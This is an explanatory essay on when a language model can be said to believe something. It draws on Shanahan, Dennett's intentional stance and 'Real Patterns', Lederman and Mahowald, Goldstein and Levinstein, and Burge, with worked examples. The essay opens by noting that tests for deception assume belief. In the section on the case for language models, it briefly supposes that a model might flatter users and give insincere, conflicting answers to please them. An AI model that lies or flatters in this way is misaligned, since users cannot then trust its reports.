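# When to say that a language model believes something: criteria from what it says and what it does

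## What does it mean to say that a language model believes something?

A belief attribution is the claim that a system believes a proposition. People often make such claims about one another, and they now make them about large language models, the programs that generate the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) compares the two uses with an example. Alice asks Bob which country is to the south of Rwanda, and Bob answers, "I think it's Burundi." Bob is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks BOT, a fictional question-answering system built around a language model, and BOT gives the same answer. Alice might reasonably remark that both Bob and BOT knew the answer.

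Both answers are correct, and they are nearly the same string of words, so whatever Alice adds by saying that Bob or BOT *believes* it must lie outside the answer. In Bob's case Shanahan finds a good deal there. Bob understands that the question comes from a person and that his reply will affect what she believes. If she doubts him he can consult a book, ask someone better informed or argue the matter out. Shanahan finds none of this behind BOT's reply. He concludes that BOT does not, properly speaking, have beliefs, though he lets Alice's remark stand as a convenient way of talking. (It is a case of the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.)

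Whether a model has beliefs affects how we interpret tests for deception. Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that anyone who tests a model for deception already assumes that it has beliefs. A false answer is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false.

### How a language model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters such as commas. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, developers run the model on an enormous body of human writing and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities, so that its predictions better match the text. To produce an answer, a separate program repeatedly runs the model, draws a token according to the probabilities and adds it to the text. The model can take in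 only what fits in its context window, which holds the conversation so far and any instructions the developer put before it.

BOT uses a hidden preamble to make the language model act as a conversation partner. The preamble presents what follows as a dialogue between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent, and it includes a couple of sample questions with answers. Alice's question goes at the end, and a likely continuation of this script is a correct reply. Modern assistants rely less on such preambles because developers train them further, often on people's ratings of which responses they prefer. In Shanahan's view, the result is still a model of how human text continues, only slightly skewed.

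A model's weights determine how probable each text is in a given context, and the same weights can produce both an assertion of p and an assertion of not-p. Shanahan imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom some of the public revere and others revile. Before any further training, a model completing "Boris Frump is a" may be equally likely to produce a compliment or a crude insult. After training on ratings that favour neutrality, the same model will produce something like "a well-known politician". The output also depends on context, so a user who asks for a speech defending Frump and then for one against him can get both from the same weights. This is one reason why Smolin and Wilder list several candidates for what holds the belief: the underlying model, a single conversation with it, or a persona that it presents.

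Shanahan uses the mechanics to argue for a stronger conclusion: knowing that the word "Burundi" probably comes next is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The bare model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" by the same operation it uses to complete "Twinkle twinkle" or a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. Only the human readers can tell that the first concerns the real world, the second a nursery rhyme and the third a novel.

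That seems right about the training task, but it leaves open what a network comes to compute in order to do the task well. A low-level description does not by itself rule out a higher-level one. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) makes this point about behaviour in general. It grants that behaviour can be explained by its implementation, but denies that this stops beliefs and desires from being useful in explaining it too.

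In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies claiming that a next-token predictor could never be part of a believer. His claim is about the use of the word "believes", which originally applied to creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result. A person can check whether a pot is full of water by going to look, but a plain chatbot cannot. He thinks we should gradually become less cautious about using the word as systems gain vision, web search, the ability to run code and eventually a body. BOT is near the low end of this range of abilities. Many of today's assistants can search the web and run code, so the verdict on BOT does not automatically apply to them.

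### What a belief is, over and above an answer

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), philosophers use the word "belief" for the attitude of regarding something as true. People can believe things they rarely think about, as most people believe that they have heads, and a belief need not include the doubt suggested by Bob's "I think". The object of a belief is a proposition, which is roughly the meaning that a sentence shares with its translation.

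Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects. On their view, beliefs typically arise from perception or by inference from other beliefs, combine with desires to produce intentions to act, and lead to assertions in favourable conditions. Alice has observed only the assertions, both from Bob and from BOT. She assumes the rest is true of Bob because she has lived among people all her life.

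Assertion is neither necessary nor sufficient for belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes a president's sycophant, who behaves as if she thought the president good and wise but believes the contrary, and a locked-in patient, who believes a great many things but cannot express any of them. Some philosophers doubt that language models assert anything. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that a model's words lack meaning because models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions, though readers can still acquire true beliefs from them. If that argument succeeds, BOT's sentence is not an assertion, but it would take a further argument to settle whether BOT has a belief, since the locked-in patient makes no assertions either.

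Believing something requires both storing the information and being able to draw on it when it bears on an inference or a plan. An encyclopedia contains the fact about Burundi, but people who say that Wikipedia "knew" it don't mean this literally. Shanahan is happy to say that a language model encodes knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

Accuracy doesn't settle whether a model believes something either. Alice said "knew", which claims more than "believed", because the traditional analysis of knowledge is justified true belief and most later accounts are repairs to it. If Bob had said "Tanzania" and meant it, he would have had a belief but not knowledge. A false statement can likewise be a candidate for something a model believes. A high score on a geography quiz is evidence that a model's answers are reliable, but an encyclopedia would do well too, so the score doesn't show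 that the model believes its answers.

Instructions can also make a model act in ways that don't reflect its beliefs. Suppose a user writes, "Assume that Burundi lies north of Rwanda, and plan me a drive there from Kigali." If the model plans a route north, it shows that it can follow instructions, but not where it believes Burundi is. People do something similar when they accept a proposition for a purpose, as a scientist may build on a theory without thinking it literally true. In other cases, an action depends on both instructions and beliefs, as in some of the decision tasks that Smolin and Wilder set for models. In one setting, the model must decide whether a patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease. If the prompt tells the model to order the test whenever the chance of disease exceeds 33 per cent, and the model estimates the chance at 40 per cent, it should order the test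 even though it thinks the patient probably doesn't have the disease. An observer who ignored the instruction would wrongly infer that the model thinks the patient probably does.

We need degrees of belief to describe the kidney case. The usual scale runs from 0, for certainty that a proposition is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. One standard way to measure a person's degree of belief is by the bets they would accept. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. Someone who thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a degree of belief p = 3(1 − p), or 0.75, that it is open, and should pay at most 75 cents for the ticket.

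It is less clear how a numerical degree of belief relates to plain belief. Someone with one lottery ticket may put the chance of losing at 0.9999 and still regard the question as open. She may also believe outright that her son is at school, though she gives that a probability well below 0.9999. If both attitudes are rational, no simple cut-off turns a degree of belief into a belief.

Smolin and Wilder apply the scale to models using what can be called a latent belief, an unobserved number between 0 and 1. They infer this number from many of a model's answers about a case, then use it to predict the model's other answers. They treat each probability the model states, and each decision that depends on the latent belief, as a noisy reading of it.

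### Three accounts of believing

Philosophers largely agree on the signs of belief but disagree about what those signs indicate. Dispositionalists think that having a belief is just being disposed to show them. On this view, for Bob to believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda is for him to be disposed to agree when asked, to show surprise at a map with Tanzania in that position, to accept what follows from the claim, and to rely on it when he travels. But few behaviours are tied to a single belief. A person who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and thinks umbrellas help. And a Muscovite of 1937 who thought Stalin's purges wrong would have had every reason to act as if he didn't. Liberal dispositionalists such as Eric Schwitzgebel therefore count private dispositions too, including the disposition to *feel* surprised. *AI Wellbeing* (2025)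 concludes that all viable versions of "narrow" dispositionalism, which looks to behaviour, attribute beliefs to language agents, systems that use a language model to plan and act. That conclusion no longer follows if belief also requires a disposition to feel surprised.

Representationalists hold that a belief is a stored representation that plays a certain role, and that the behaviour is its effect. When Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, Kai's memory stores a representation with that content. Days later, during a video about molluscs, that representation causes Kai to mention the fact. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists what this approach looks for in a language model: a state that carries information, can have effects, has a content that could be true or false, and plays a certain role in how the whole system functions. The last condition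 matters most. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field and so steer them towards oxygen-poor water. Fred Dretske counted the magnets as representing a direction, but denied that the bacteria have beliefs, because they lack a learned and integrated system of such states. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions from several theories of representation. They rightly investigate a model's dispositions to act as a separate matter, since the bacteria also pass that kind of test for representation.

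According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if an observer can predict or explain its behaviour well enough by attributing them to it. Suppose Heddy boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on supplies. These actions look unrelated when described only as physical movements, but they form a pattern once an observer supposes that she thinks a hurricane may be coming and wants to be safe. Because the observer attributes beliefs and desires together, the view can easily accommodate the fact that someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. The difficulty is that the view may attribute beliefs to too many systems. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would have beliefs, and *AI Wellbeing* notes that some versions of the view might extend them to thermometers. One remedy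 is to add background conditions that a system must meet before its interpretability counts as evidence of belief. Two incompatible interpretations may also fit a system equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which belief it really has, a feature of the view that Dennett and Donald Davidson both embraced.

### What could count as evidence

Whichever account is right, an observer has broadly the same two kinds of evidence, stated and behavioural. Stated evidence is what a model answers when asked whether something is true or how likely it is. Behavioural evidence is what it does in tasks where the right action depends on whether that thing is true. A language model usually produces both as text, so the task is what distinguishes them. Asking "Is Burundi south of Rwanda?" elicits stated evidence, while asking for driving directions from Kigali to Burundi, with no hint about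 which way to go, elicits behavioural evidence. Smolin and Wilder collect both kinds about the same cases. In one of their settings, the party game Werewolf, they ask a model how probable it is that a given player is the hidden werewolf and whether it would vote to eliminate that player.

Internal evidence comes from the computation between a model's input and output. Researchers commonly gather it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's activations (the numbers it computes before producing its next token).

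If a model answers that Burundi is south, plans its routes accordingly and has an internal state that tracks the fact and influences both the answer and the routes, all three camps can agree that there is a good case that the model believes it. Their disagreement begins to matter when the evidence conflicts, for example when a model gives the right answer but sends the driver north. An interpretationist would then look for the attribution that best fits everything the model says and does, while a representationalist would want to know whether the two tasks draw on the same stored state.

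Arguments of this kind easily stall on the objection that a language model cannot *really* believe anything. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids this objection by speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes that p if an interpreter can make sense of its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this is the interpretationist's definition word for word, except that Chalmers uses it to define a new term and not as a theory of belief. Someone can then ask whether a coding assistant quasi-believes that it is writing for Linux or for Windows, which affects the commands it will produce, without settling whether it really believes anything.

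The prefix "quasi-" does not lower the standard of evidence, however. A system whose answers and actions were too erratic to interpret would lack quasi-beliefs too, so we still need criteria for attributing them. The term also leaves open whether models have beliefs, and saying that they have *only* quasi-beliefs would deny that they do.

Whether a language model is conscious may have no bearing on what evidence would justify saying that it believes Burundi is south of Rwanda. *AI Wellbeing* reports that most theories of belief and desire suggest no necessary connection with conscious experience. But John Searle held that mental states must be at least potentially conscious, and Declan Smithies argues that to believe something is to feel conviction or be disposed to feel it. If either is right, no number of consistent answers and sensible route plans could show that a system that feels nothing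 has beliefs, though they could still show that it has quasi-beliefs.

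## When does Dennett's intentional stance support attributing a belief?

To use interpretationism as a test of belief, one needs to know how an observer gets from a belief to a prediction and how good the predictions have to be. Dennett (1981) addresses both questions in *True Believers*, with examples ranging from people to clams and thermostats.

### Three ways to predict a system

An observer who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics. Chemists do this in the laboratory, and cooks do it when they predict what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. An observer who takes the *design stance* assumes instead that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This method fails if the clock stops working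 as designed, so an observer would have to return to physics to predict what it would do if someone pumped it full of liquid helium.

The *intentional stance*, which predicts what a system will do from its beliefs and desires, is a further shortcut with further risks. For example, someone who has never read a chess computer's program can predict that the computer won't take your knight, on the grounds that it knows it would lose its rook a few moves later.

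All three stances can be applied to a language model. From the physical stance, an engineer could in principle predict its next word from the currents in its chips. From the design stance, one might predict that an assistant will answer a geography question correctly because its developers trained it to. From the intentional stance, one predicts the same answer because the model believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda and wants to help. The design and intentional stances work equally well for predicting a single correct answer, so attributing the belief adds nothing. Attributing a belief becomes useful when the model is wrong. If a model puts Tanzania where Burundi should be, an observer using the design stance can conclude only that something has malfunctioned. An observer who attributes the false belief can predict which other borders the model will get wrong and which road it will recommend.

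### From beliefs and desires to a prediction

To take Dennett's intentional stance, we first decide to treat the system as rational. We then work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and after that which desires it ought to have on the same grounds. Finally, we predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires.

Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. The restriction to interests is needed because people don't ordinarily know, for example, the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers in a room, though they could count. Applying the rule attributes slightly too many beliefs to people, because they forget things, and no false ones. A false belief has to arise from other beliefs, most of them true. For example,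 someone may wrongly believe that p because he rightly believes that Jones told him so, that Jones is clever and that Jones did not want to deceive him. For desires, the observer starts with a familiar list (survival, food, comfort and so on) and adds whatever the system believes is the best means to them. For rationality, the observer first assumes that the system believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never believes a contradiction, then lowers this standard as the system's behaviour requires.

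Dennett points out that language makes people express their convictions more exactly than they hold them. A diner who asks for baked beans would be startled if the waiter asked how many. Nearly everything a language model does is text, so there is a greater risk of attributing beliefs to it that are too exact. A model that puts the chance of rain at 37 per cent need not hold a belief that precise.

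Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* gives an example to which the whole procedure can be applied. A user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks it to list Lu's features. The model's relevant experience is the prompt and whatever it learned about professors in training. So it ought to believe that Lu is a French history professor and that such people do research, teach, hold office hours and read French. It also ought to want to answer the question. The observer therefore predicts that the list will include those features.

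This is weak evidence so far. The words "professor" and "French history" often appear near all of those items, so a tally of which words go together would yield much the same list. The observer needs cases where the two explanations predict different answers. Suppose the user adds that Lu left the university last spring to open a bakery. A rational believer would stop believing that Lu teaches and holds office hours but would still believe that Lu knows French, and would still name Lu when asked who in the village could translate a letter from Lyon. It is hard to see why a tally of word associations would keep and drop exactly the same items.

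Lederman and Mahowald judge explanations that cite beliefs and desires by their accuracy, their power (whether they make predictions in a wide range of circumstances that one can specify independently) and their tractability (how easily one can derive the predictions). The explanation that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is tractable but has no power, because we can only find out when the apple wants to fall by watching it. Explaining a person's behaviour by her wish for coffee has more power, because we can predict that she won't want another after several cups and may well want one tomorrow. How well an explanation must meet these standards can depend on the alternatives, so the observer has to compare a belief attribution with rival descriptions of the same behaviour.

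### What makes an attribution true

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses pictures of dots to argue that predictive success is enough to make it *true* that someone believes something.

Dennett printed six patterns of dots, which he calls frames. Each has 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A simple program prints ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row, which makes five black bars. It also adds noise, from 1 per cent in the cleanest frame to 50 per cent in the worst. The bars are still visible at 25 per cent noise, but nobody can see them at 50 per cent.

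Are the bars really there in a speckled frame? Dennett's answer turns on what it would take to send the frame to someone else. The sender can always transmit the colour of every dot in turn, which takes 900 bits and works equally well for pure noise. If the frame has bars, though, the sender can transmit the rule and then the exceptions. On Dennett's definition a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. (He adapts this from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defines a series as random when nothing shorter than a verbatim copy will specify it.)

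Information theory gives the price of the exceptions. If noise flips each dot independently with probability q, the best code for the exceptions needs on average 900 × H(q) bits, where

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q).

That comes to about 73 bits when 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, 422 bits at 10 per cent and 730 bits at 25 per cent, plus a short statement of the rule. At 50 per cent it reaches 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing.

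So the bars can be real in a frame where a quarter of the dots break the rule. Dennett thinks the same of belief. An interpretation of someone's behaviour can fail fairly often and still describe a real pattern, provided that the interpretation plus a list of its errors is shorter than a full description of the behaviour. This is an analogy, since he doesn't count the bits in anybody's behaviour, but it explains why he tolerates mispredictions and why he thinks the pattern doesn't depend on who is looking.

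An observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but Dennett holds that whether it works is an objective matter, even if a cleverer observer could predict behaviour without it. In *True Believers*, he imagines Martians whose physics lets them predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, without attributing any beliefs to him. Countless other finger movements, or another person's, would have had the same effect on the market, and Martians who failed to notice this would have missed something objective. To believe that p, on this view, is to be a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and extensively, and whose most predictive interpretation includes p among its beliefs.

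### The case for language models

Lederman and Mahowald think that interpretationists already have reason to attribute beliefs to language models. Models can, imperfectly, solve mathematical word problems, keep track of the things mentioned in a text and reason about social situations, and this behaviour is much easier to predict by attributing beliefs to them than by examining their weights. A second argument of theirs starts from newly invented names.

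Lederman and Mahowald challenge a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that language models pass on human knowledge as libraries and photocopiers do, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a photocopied sentence about Shakespeare refers to the poet because its marks trace back to an author who was writing about him. Lederman and Mahowald show how this account could extend to new sentences made of old words, but they doubt that it can extend to new names. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", an eighteenth-century pamphleteer who attacked the French monarchy, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description recognisably fits Robespierre. But if the name is new, as the task requires, no human author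 ever used it for him, so the model can't have copied the reference from anyone.

Lederman and Mahowald consider whether some other human makes the model's new name refer to someone. The people who rated the model's answers during training might do so, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such training could also do the task well enough. The developers are another candidate, but they might have built the same model only to measure the probability of sentences. The user might intend the name to refer to someone, but a random process could by chance produce the same prompt with no user behind it. They find the reader the most promising candidate, but a theory on which readers confer meaning tends to count too many things as meaningful. If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, though the frog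 would not be speaking English. On a standard theory that goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke, people introduce a name by intending to refer to something with it. A model that has intentions could do the same, which would solve the puzzle. Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that the case should raise our confidence that models have attitudes such as intentions.

Critics can reverse the argument. On the view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025), "Marion Starlight" names nobody, because models lack the intentions that a name requires. The example alone can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether the name refers at all. One paragraph of output is also a small sample by Dennett's standards. An observer who thinks the model had Robespierre in mind should ask it where Starlight was born and who Starlight's allies were,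 and should expect it to answer Arras and Saint-Just. If the answers began to fit some other revolutionary, that would count against the attribution, whatever one thinks about names.

Goldstein and Levinstein draw some of their evidence about how models act from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. In an experiment by Mei and colleagues, the GPT-3 version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous proposals after it had played the responder. The GPT-4 version didn't change its proposals, but it asked for less as responder after it had been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can use game theory. But imitating human players might also produce these shifts, so they are rather weak support for attributing beliefs in particular.

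Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a large task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and revise the plan when the plan fails. It is natural to explain this behaviour by what the agent believes about the state of the code. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that the user sets the agent's goals, that a session typically begins with no memory of the last, and that training, standing instructions and the user's request all influence the agent's behaviour without a clear order of priority. The fact that the user sets the goals does not seem to count against attributing beliefs. If anything, an observer who already knows the goal can more easily infer the beliefs from the actions.

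Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about instability, because a slight change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does. They suggest two possible replies. Each session might contain a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation, so that conflicting answers would be evidence of lying. The second reply is risky because an interpreter who can count any answer as sincere or as flattery, whichever fits, is no longer predicting anything. To make predictions, she would have to say in advance when the model will flatter and what it will then say. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the matter open and judge the evidence on action inconclusive.

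According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. But describing a model's output as an "answer" may already go beyond the evidence. Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing* that people converse for reasons. We ask a question because we want to know something and believe that the hearer may know it. A critic can therefore accept that a model produces replies but deny that it is answering anyone.

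### Thermostats and lecterns

A common objection to the intentional stance is that it attributes belief too easily. Dennett raises it himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew that it would, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The lectern isn't a believer, because the stance adds no predictive power.

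The thermostat is a harder case, because one can predict that it will turn off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. Dennett counts it as having beliefs, but cautions that its states mean very little. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about its workings makes its states concern heat. Engineers could make it able to see people shivering, hear someone tell it the temperature, and use geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December. They could also have it choose its fuel and look for the cheapest dealer. With each addition, fewer interpretations of its states fit, until in practice only one does. Dennett doesn't think belief begins at any particular step in this process.

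This reply won't satisfy anyone who is sure that thermostats believe nothing, but it does make sense of the question of how much a system's behaviour supports attributing one *particular* belief. A plain chatbot's uses of "Burundi" fit together with thousands of other words about borders, rivers and capitals, which rules out most alternative readings, but the chatbot can't look at the place or go there. In reply to a similar worry, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that text about cats is an effect of cats, so a causal chain runs from the animals to the model. They add that some models now take in images and control robots, so an objection based on text alone doesn't cover every system.

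### The look-up table

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some length, say an hour. At each turn it looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Its conversation is as good as a person's, and an observer could predict it just as well by attributing beliefs to the machine, yet it seems absurd to say that the machine thinks.

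Lederman and Mahowald discuss a similar but more modest case, the early chat program ELIZA. They say that even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, that person would be wrong to attribute beliefs to it, because we could predict its mistakes better by describing it as a look-up table. This argument doesn't apply to Block's machine, which by hypothesis makes no such mistakes.

A different reply to Block draws on *True Believers*, where Dennett notes that when designers add even ten per cent more inputs or words to a system, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. If a conversation had twenty turns and the user could say only a thousand different things at each, the machine's table would need replies for 10⁶⁰ conversations, more than anything of feasible size could store. A real system that converses this well must therefore rely on compact, general principles, so predicting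 it successfully from the intentional stance is indirect evidence about its internal workings. The reply doesn't refute Block's claim about what is possible in principle, so an interpretationist must still either accept that the imaginary machine has beliefs or add a condition on how a believer works inside.

With actual models, the worry is that they have memorised their training data, and researchers can test for this. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Every game starts with one of four opening moves. The researchers left all the games that began with one of these moves out of the training data, and the model played just as well in those games as in the others. A model that only looked up stored games could not have done this, because it would have had no games with that opening. This doesn't show that the model reasons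 from a few simple principles, though. Goldstein and Levinstein also report a suggestion that it picks its moves with thousands of narrow rules, which would put it somewhere between Block's table and a player who understands the game.

### "It only predicts text"

Some critics object that next-token prediction already explains everything a language model does, without any mention of beliefs.

Saying that a model produces likely text predicts very little until someone specifies which text is likely. To work out how a passage about Lu will probably continue, most people would ask what someone who believed Lu was a French historian would write, so they would still be using the belief to make the prediction. Calculating the output from the weights would predict it perfectly, but this takes billions of operations for every token. Lederman and Mahowald contrast this with older programs that chose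 each word by counting short word sequences. An observer could often see why those programs chose a particular word, so the mechanical description was easy to use and talk of beliefs added nothing.

Dennett uses John Conway's Game of Life as an example of a system with no hidden workings. Each square of a grid is on or off, and one rule about its eight neighbours determines its next state. In principle, a computer built out of these squares could play chess. Anyone could predict its moves without error by applying the rule to a few trillion squares over a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who realised that it was playing chess could usually predict them in her head instead, by working out White's best move. The system is playing chess even though the rule holds for every square.

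The objection is a debunking argument, one that tries to explain away the appearance of a mind. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) distinguishes two strategies for such arguments. One gives a different causal explanation of the behaviour. The other shows that an impressive ability is not robust and fails to generalise as it should. The paper argues that neither strategy refutes every attribution of mental states to language models. It defends everyday attributions of belief and desire as reasonable but open to defeat, and urges more caution about consciousness.

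By Dennett's criterion, failures to generalise count more heavily against attributing a belief to a model than causal explanations of its output do, because each failure is a prediction that the attribution got wrong. A causal explanation counts against the attribution only if it predicts something that the attribution misses. "It predicts text" rarely does, but "it agrees with whatever the user has just said" might. If that second explanation predicts the model's answers about Burundi better than attributing any belief about Burundi does, the observer should prefer it.

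### Only a manner of speaking?

Shanahan accepts Alice's remark about BOT as a convenient way of talking but not as literally true. Dennett would question that contrast. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which no one can find by cutting an object open but which engineers need in order to build things that don't fall over. The centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he has ever lost exists in the same sense, but it is useless. Dennett takes centres of gravity seriously because they help describe real forces, and beliefs because they help predict what people do. Popularity isn't enough, since astrology also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns, but those patterns don't predict events well enough for anyone to get rich by betting on them.

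This partly answers Shanahan, though he could accept all of it and still say that BOT's pattern is too poor to count as belief. BOT can only reply, so there are few situations in which to test an attribution. The enriched thermostat suggests that Dennett would take this objection seriously. The two would then disagree mainly about whether to call patterns at the poor end of the scale "belief".

### The evidence an observer needs

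A prediction can support attributing a belief without being exact. In a typical chess position very many moves are legal, but Dennett reckons that perhaps half a dozen have anything to be said for them. An observer who assumes that the player wants to win can therefore rule out most moves, even if she can't tell which one the player will make. Testers of language models can likewise check whether attributing a belief helps them predict outputs better than chance. A yes-or-no question about Burundi leaves little room for improvement, because a random guess would be right half the time. A request to plan a week's drive from Kigali leaves far more, and so do different kinds of task that depend on the same fact. The tester should also write down her predictions before she sees the output, or she may fit the beliefs to the behaviour, as with the lectern.

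A single successful prediction, however striking, is weak evidence that an interpretation is right. Dennett describes two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman, Ella, in slightly different ways. They agree about most of what she will do but sometimes disagree seriously. Brown may be right in one disagreement and Jones in another, and each can dismiss his own misses as noise. Only a long record of predictions can show which interpretation is better, and even that may not settle it. If both do equally well and neither can improve by studying the other's successes, Dennett holds that no deeper fact settles which beliefs Ella really has. Still, an interpreter can't plausibly explain away every miss as noise or by attributing another belief. For example, someone who insists that Ella thought the gun was unloaded because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates probably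 has the weaker interpretation.

With a language model, the rival descriptions will often include some that involve no belief about the matter, such as an association between words or a habit of agreeing with the user. To compare them in Lu's case, a tester could write a hundred new tasks on which the descriptions predict different behavior, run the model, and count how many results each predicts correctly. (Smolin and Wilder's latent belief is a statistical way of doing this counting.) If the simpler description, "it repeats whatever the user last said about Lu", predicts as many results correctly as the belief does, the observer has no reason yet to attribute a belief.

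## What does Burge require of a believer?

Tyler Burge, an American philosopher of mind and language, asks what form a state must have to be a belief, and what a creature must be able to do before it can have states of that form. Dennett instead begins with a system's behaviour and asks which beliefs would best predict it. On Burge's account, some animals without language have propositional thoughts, while many states that represent the world accurately are not beliefs. He developed the account in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), a book about perception, and in *Steps Toward Origins of Propositional Thought* (2010, online 2018).

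### Perception without propositions

An amoeba responds to light, and biologists can explain its response by what the light does at its surface. Human sight needs a different kind of explanation, according to a review of Burge's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The same pattern of light on the retina could come from many different scenes, so the visual system has to select one. It also has to keep representing a thing as the same while the stimulation changes. Coliva (2012), in *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity*, gives the example of a white wall that looks the same colour all over even when it is unevenly lit. Burge calls these abilities perceptual constancies. He holds that any system with them perceives, and conjectures that only such systems do.

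A perceptual state can be right or wrong about the world, but Burge doesn't count it as a belief. It has one element that picks out a particular thing and another that attributes a property to it, so its content is closer to the phrase "that round body" than to the sentence "that body is round". In perception the two elements always work together. Someone looking at a hillside can see a dark smudge as a body, but nothing in what she sees means "not", "or" or "every".

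In thought, a person can use a concept without attributing it to the thing they are thinking about. Aguilera (2018), in *Why the Content of Animal Thought cannot be Propositional*, quotes several of Burge's examples. A person who thinks that the smudge on the hill is *not* a body uses the concept of a body without attributing it to the smudge. So does someone who thinks that if the smudge is a body, it is a large one. Burge calls this pure predication, and in his sense a state is propositional only if its content contains a pure predicate. Many philosophers use "propositional" more broadly. They would say that any representation of a fact has a proposition as its content, so seeing the wall as white would qualify.

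Nobody can observe pure predication directly, so Burge takes propositional inference as a sign of it. Propositional inference is reasoning from one true-or-false content to another by virtue of their structure. For example, "if p then q; p; so q" is valid whatever p and q are about. A creature that reasons with "if", "or" and "not" has to entertain contents that it doesn't assert, and Burge thinks this is how concepts become independent of perception. On Aguilera's reading, Burge holds that pure predication makes a content propositional, and that deductive inference is the evidence that a creature is capable of pure predication.

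### The ape and the empty container

Burge's main evidence comes from experiments that Josep Call ran with great apes. In one of them, the experimenter shows an ape a piece of food, closes a hand around it, reaches into one container and then another, and opens the hand to show that it is empty. The food must now be in one of the two containers. The experimenter shows the ape that one container is empty and lets the ape choose. Some apes choose the other container without looking inside.

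Burge takes this to be inference by exclusion: the food is in A or in B, it isn't in A, so it is in B. He considers two explanations that don't involve deduction. José Luis Bermúdez suggests that the animal represents pairs of contraries, such as presence and absence, and moves from one to the other. Michael Rescorla suggests that the animal has mental maps and reasons about them with probabilities. Burge objects that Bermúdez needs a new pair of contraries for every new kind of problem, and that maps can represent only spatial matters. He thinks animals also exclude alternatives when they reason about causes and whether objects persist. A general capacity for deduction would explain all these cases.

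The ape asserts nothing, so if Burge is right, behavioural evidence alone can justify saying that a creature has propositional thoughts. A coding agent can provide similar evidence. Suppose that a fault must lie in one of two files and a test rules out the first. An agent that then opens the second file, without being told to or saying where the fault lies, has done roughly what the ape did. Burge wrote before such agents existed, so the comparison is an inference from his argument. It is also imperfect because the agent, unlike the ape, has learned from a vast number of written accounts of people finding faults this way.

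### Can a creature infer without predicates?

Aguilera agrees that deduction is often the best explanation of what these animals do, but she denies that it shows their thoughts to be propositional in Burge's sense. In "A or B, not A, so B", the letters stand for whole contents, and the inference is valid whatever their internal structure. An ape might therefore reject a whole content like one it has had in perception, such as food being in *that* container. Aguilera thinks it could do this without being able to separate the property from the thing. A creature with real predicates would understand what it is for anything to be food. It could use its concepts in general thoughts, such as that all food spoils, and in unusual combinations, such as the metaphor "money is blood". Call's experiments don't test for either ability.

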